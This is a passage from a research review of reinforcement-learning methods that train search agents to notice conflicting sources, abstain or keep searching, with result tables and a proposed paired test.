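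The reward for abstaining depends on how hard a question usually is, not on whether the agent found conflicting sources in a particular run. Suppose two equally good sources give different dates, so the agent's credence in each date is 0.50. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining is at most 0.45 before the adjustment during training, so the agent does better by guessing, even on the hardest questions.

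When Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent on questions with deleted evidence, it almost never abstained. In one test set, 60% of runs ended with a request for a fifth search, which the harness didn't allow, and 27% ended in a wrong guess. Allowing eight searches raised abstention only to about 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues had trained the agent with up to 20 turns and five passages per search, so its tendency to abstain may not carry over to other harnesses.

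### Looking for evidence against an answer

An agent can also look for contradictions before it comes across one. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a Searcher, which proposes answers, and Falsifiers, which try to refute them. When the Searcher updates its notes, a separate Falsifier for each candidate answer searches for evidence that the answer violates a condition in the question. The Falsifier then reports a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain" and suggests further searches. The Searcher reads the reports and continues.

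In one run, the Searcher proposed Alibaba as the company that matched a list of clues. The Falsifier found that Alibaba's listing year and its finance chief's background and appointment date didn't fit. The Searcher dropped Alibaba and found the right company, VNET.

The agent first learns to imitate successful runs, then trains with reinforcement learning that gives rewards at three levels. The whole run earns a reward if the final answer is right. Each stage of research earns credit if it helps find an intermediate fact. A language model also grades each step as harmful, neutral, useful or critical, and can give credit for refuting an unsupported answer or resolving a conflict, even if the final answer is wrong.

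The table gives average scores over five research benchmarks for Qwen3.5-4B.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harness, no special training | 51.8 |
| Falsifier added, no special training | 55.5 |
| Falsifier and imitation | 60.5 |
| Falsifier, imitation and reward for the final answer only | 60.1 |
| Full FALCA | 64.7 |
| Full FALCA without the Falsifier | 52.8 |

Rewarding only the final answer did not improve on imitation training, while the more detailed rewards added about four points. The Falsifier seems to matter a great deal to the trained agent. But for the untrained model, more than half of the total gain from adding the Falsifier came from a benchmark that involves collecting many separate facts. With the Falsifier, the untrained model's score on another benchmark, GAIA, fell from 65.0 to 62.1. So part of the initial benefit may have come from better organized notes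 rather than from refuting wrong answers.

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a controlled comparison of training methods for search agents, found that rewarding intermediate steps can overcorrect, improving one aspect of searching at the expense of another. The Falsifier uses the same underlying model and search tool as the Searcher, so both could accept the same false page. Dou and colleagues didn't test FALCA with planted claims.

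### Keeping track of sources

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses conflicts between search results and the model's memory. For each query, the software collects search results and separately prompts the model for what it remembers, with its earlier reasoning hidden. The model then receives both, labeled "external" and "internal", and must indicate which kind of information it is using before it answers.

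The agent earns 1 for a right answer, 0.2 for following the required format, and another 0.1 if its answer matches the source it declared. With Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy over seven question sets was 41.4%, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1. In 4.05% of runs, down from 16.08%, a judge model found that the reasoning wasn't based on the supplied information. Without the reward for matching the source, the share was 6.75%, so most of the reduction came from displaying the two sources separately.

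The drop may overstate how much more faithful the agent became. The judge checks whether the reasoning depends on facts in the information block, which in SOAR's format also includes what the model recalls from memory. The same unsupported claim from memory could therefore count as fabrication for Search-R1 but as supplied information for SOAR.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training examples, choosing questions that the model could answer from memory. Average accuracy fell by 1.9 points for SOAR and 3.9 for Search-R1. SOAR showed some resistance to bad training data, but these results don't show how the trained agent responds when two pages disagree. Both pages would be external, so an answer taken from either would match the declared source.

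Zhao and colleagues go further and judge how an answer uses conflicting sources. Their method asks a series of questions and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited documents support it?
3. Do those documents have independent origins?
4. If the retrieved documents conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer attribute the disagreement to the right sources or, if there is none, avoid overstating or understating the agreement?
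6. If there is a conflict, does the answer weigh the sources' authority, recency and internal consistency?

The score is the number of the question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. In 256 real runs of a Tencent search assistant, every answer had passed a correctness check, but 33.2% failed the third question and another 12.5% missed a conflict.

Natural runs contain few examples of the later steps, so the researchers edited retrieved documents and answers to create more. They trained a reward model, which scores another model's answers, and tested it on CSEG-Bench, a set of 1,160 cases. The reward model, based on Qwen3-4B, gave exactly the right score in 83.9% of cases, up from 38.3% before training. The best model without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% but generated more than six times as much text.

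Zhao and colleagues then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed sets of documents. On 512 questions, the average score given by an independent judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers scoring at least 5 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

Much of this gain came from better citations. The number of answers that failed the first question fell from 186 to 20. The number that failed the fourth question, by missing a conflict, rose from 63 to 110 because many more answers reached it. Among the answers that reached it, the share that failed fell only from 39% to 35%. Those answers may have involved harder questions after training, but the small drop is weak evidence that the model became better at noticing conflicts.

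The model also couldn't search for more documents. If it could, the third question would reward finding a second independent source. But two independent sources that agree can already earn the top score, and another search might reveal a conflict that the agent would have to handle well in its answer. An agent might therefore learn to stop once it found two sources that agreed.

*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to mark each search result as useful or not. Marking results this way can remove misleading text, but it doesn't teach an agent to find the source that would settle a disagreement.

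### Whether conflict causes the extra searching

None of these methods has clearly taught agents to search more because their evidence conflicts. *EchoSpec* comes closest, since Yang and colleagues counted searches with and without false claims. The table includes AutoRefine, another agent trained by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Searches without echoes | Searches with eight false echoes |
|---|---|---|
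| Search-R1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| AutoRefine | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| AWA-RL | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| *EchoSpec* | 2.7 | 2.8 |

*EchoSpec* removed the tendency to stop early when echoes were present. The increase of 0.1 searches is too small to show that conflict prompted more checking, and with one of two other search tools the number of searches fell slightly. Yang and colleagues also report that the share of runs with three or more searches rose from 49% to 61%, but they don't make clear whether this compares numbers of echoes or stages of training.

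Even a larger increase could have another cause. Echoes push the primary evidence down the search results, so an agent may need more searches to find it whether or not the echoes are true. The *EchoSpec* agent reached the evidence in 31.3% of runs with eight true echoes and 25.8% of runs with eight false ones, while the agent trained without demonstrations reached it in about 9% of runs in both cases. This suggests *EchoSpec* taught a general habit of looking for primary evidence. That habit is useful because the agent often can't see a conflict until it finds the evidence, and by then it has little reason to search further.

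The other results are harder to interpret because they don't separate questions with conflicting evidence from the rest. Dou and colleagues report that FALCA's detailed rewards led to an average of 63.6 searches, compared with 47.7 under a more standard training method, but falsifiers examine candidates whether or not a conflict has appeared. SOAR's searches rose during training and settled at about 1.6 per question.

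A clearer test would compare the agent's searching when sources agree and when they disagree, as proposed earlier, both before and after training. Suppose that before training the agent makes two further searches whether or not its sources agree. The table shows what two different effects of training would look like.

| Agent | Further searches when pages agree | Further searches when pages disagree |
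|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 |
| After training, searches more overall | 3 | 3 |
| After training, responds to conflict | 2 | 3 |

A test of whether agents check further when sources disagree should use two versions of each task. In both, the first search should return two pages in the same positions and with the same wording, except that the pages give the same date in one version and different dates in the other. The primary evidence should be equally easy to find in both. Researchers would count the searches that follow and record whether each one reaches an independent source. The paired histories in CaRT could provide similar examples for training, labeled "continue" only where another source could settle the disagreement. The test should also include conflicts that no available source can settle, because an agent that searches longer on those has learned to react to disagreement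 without considering whether another search would help.
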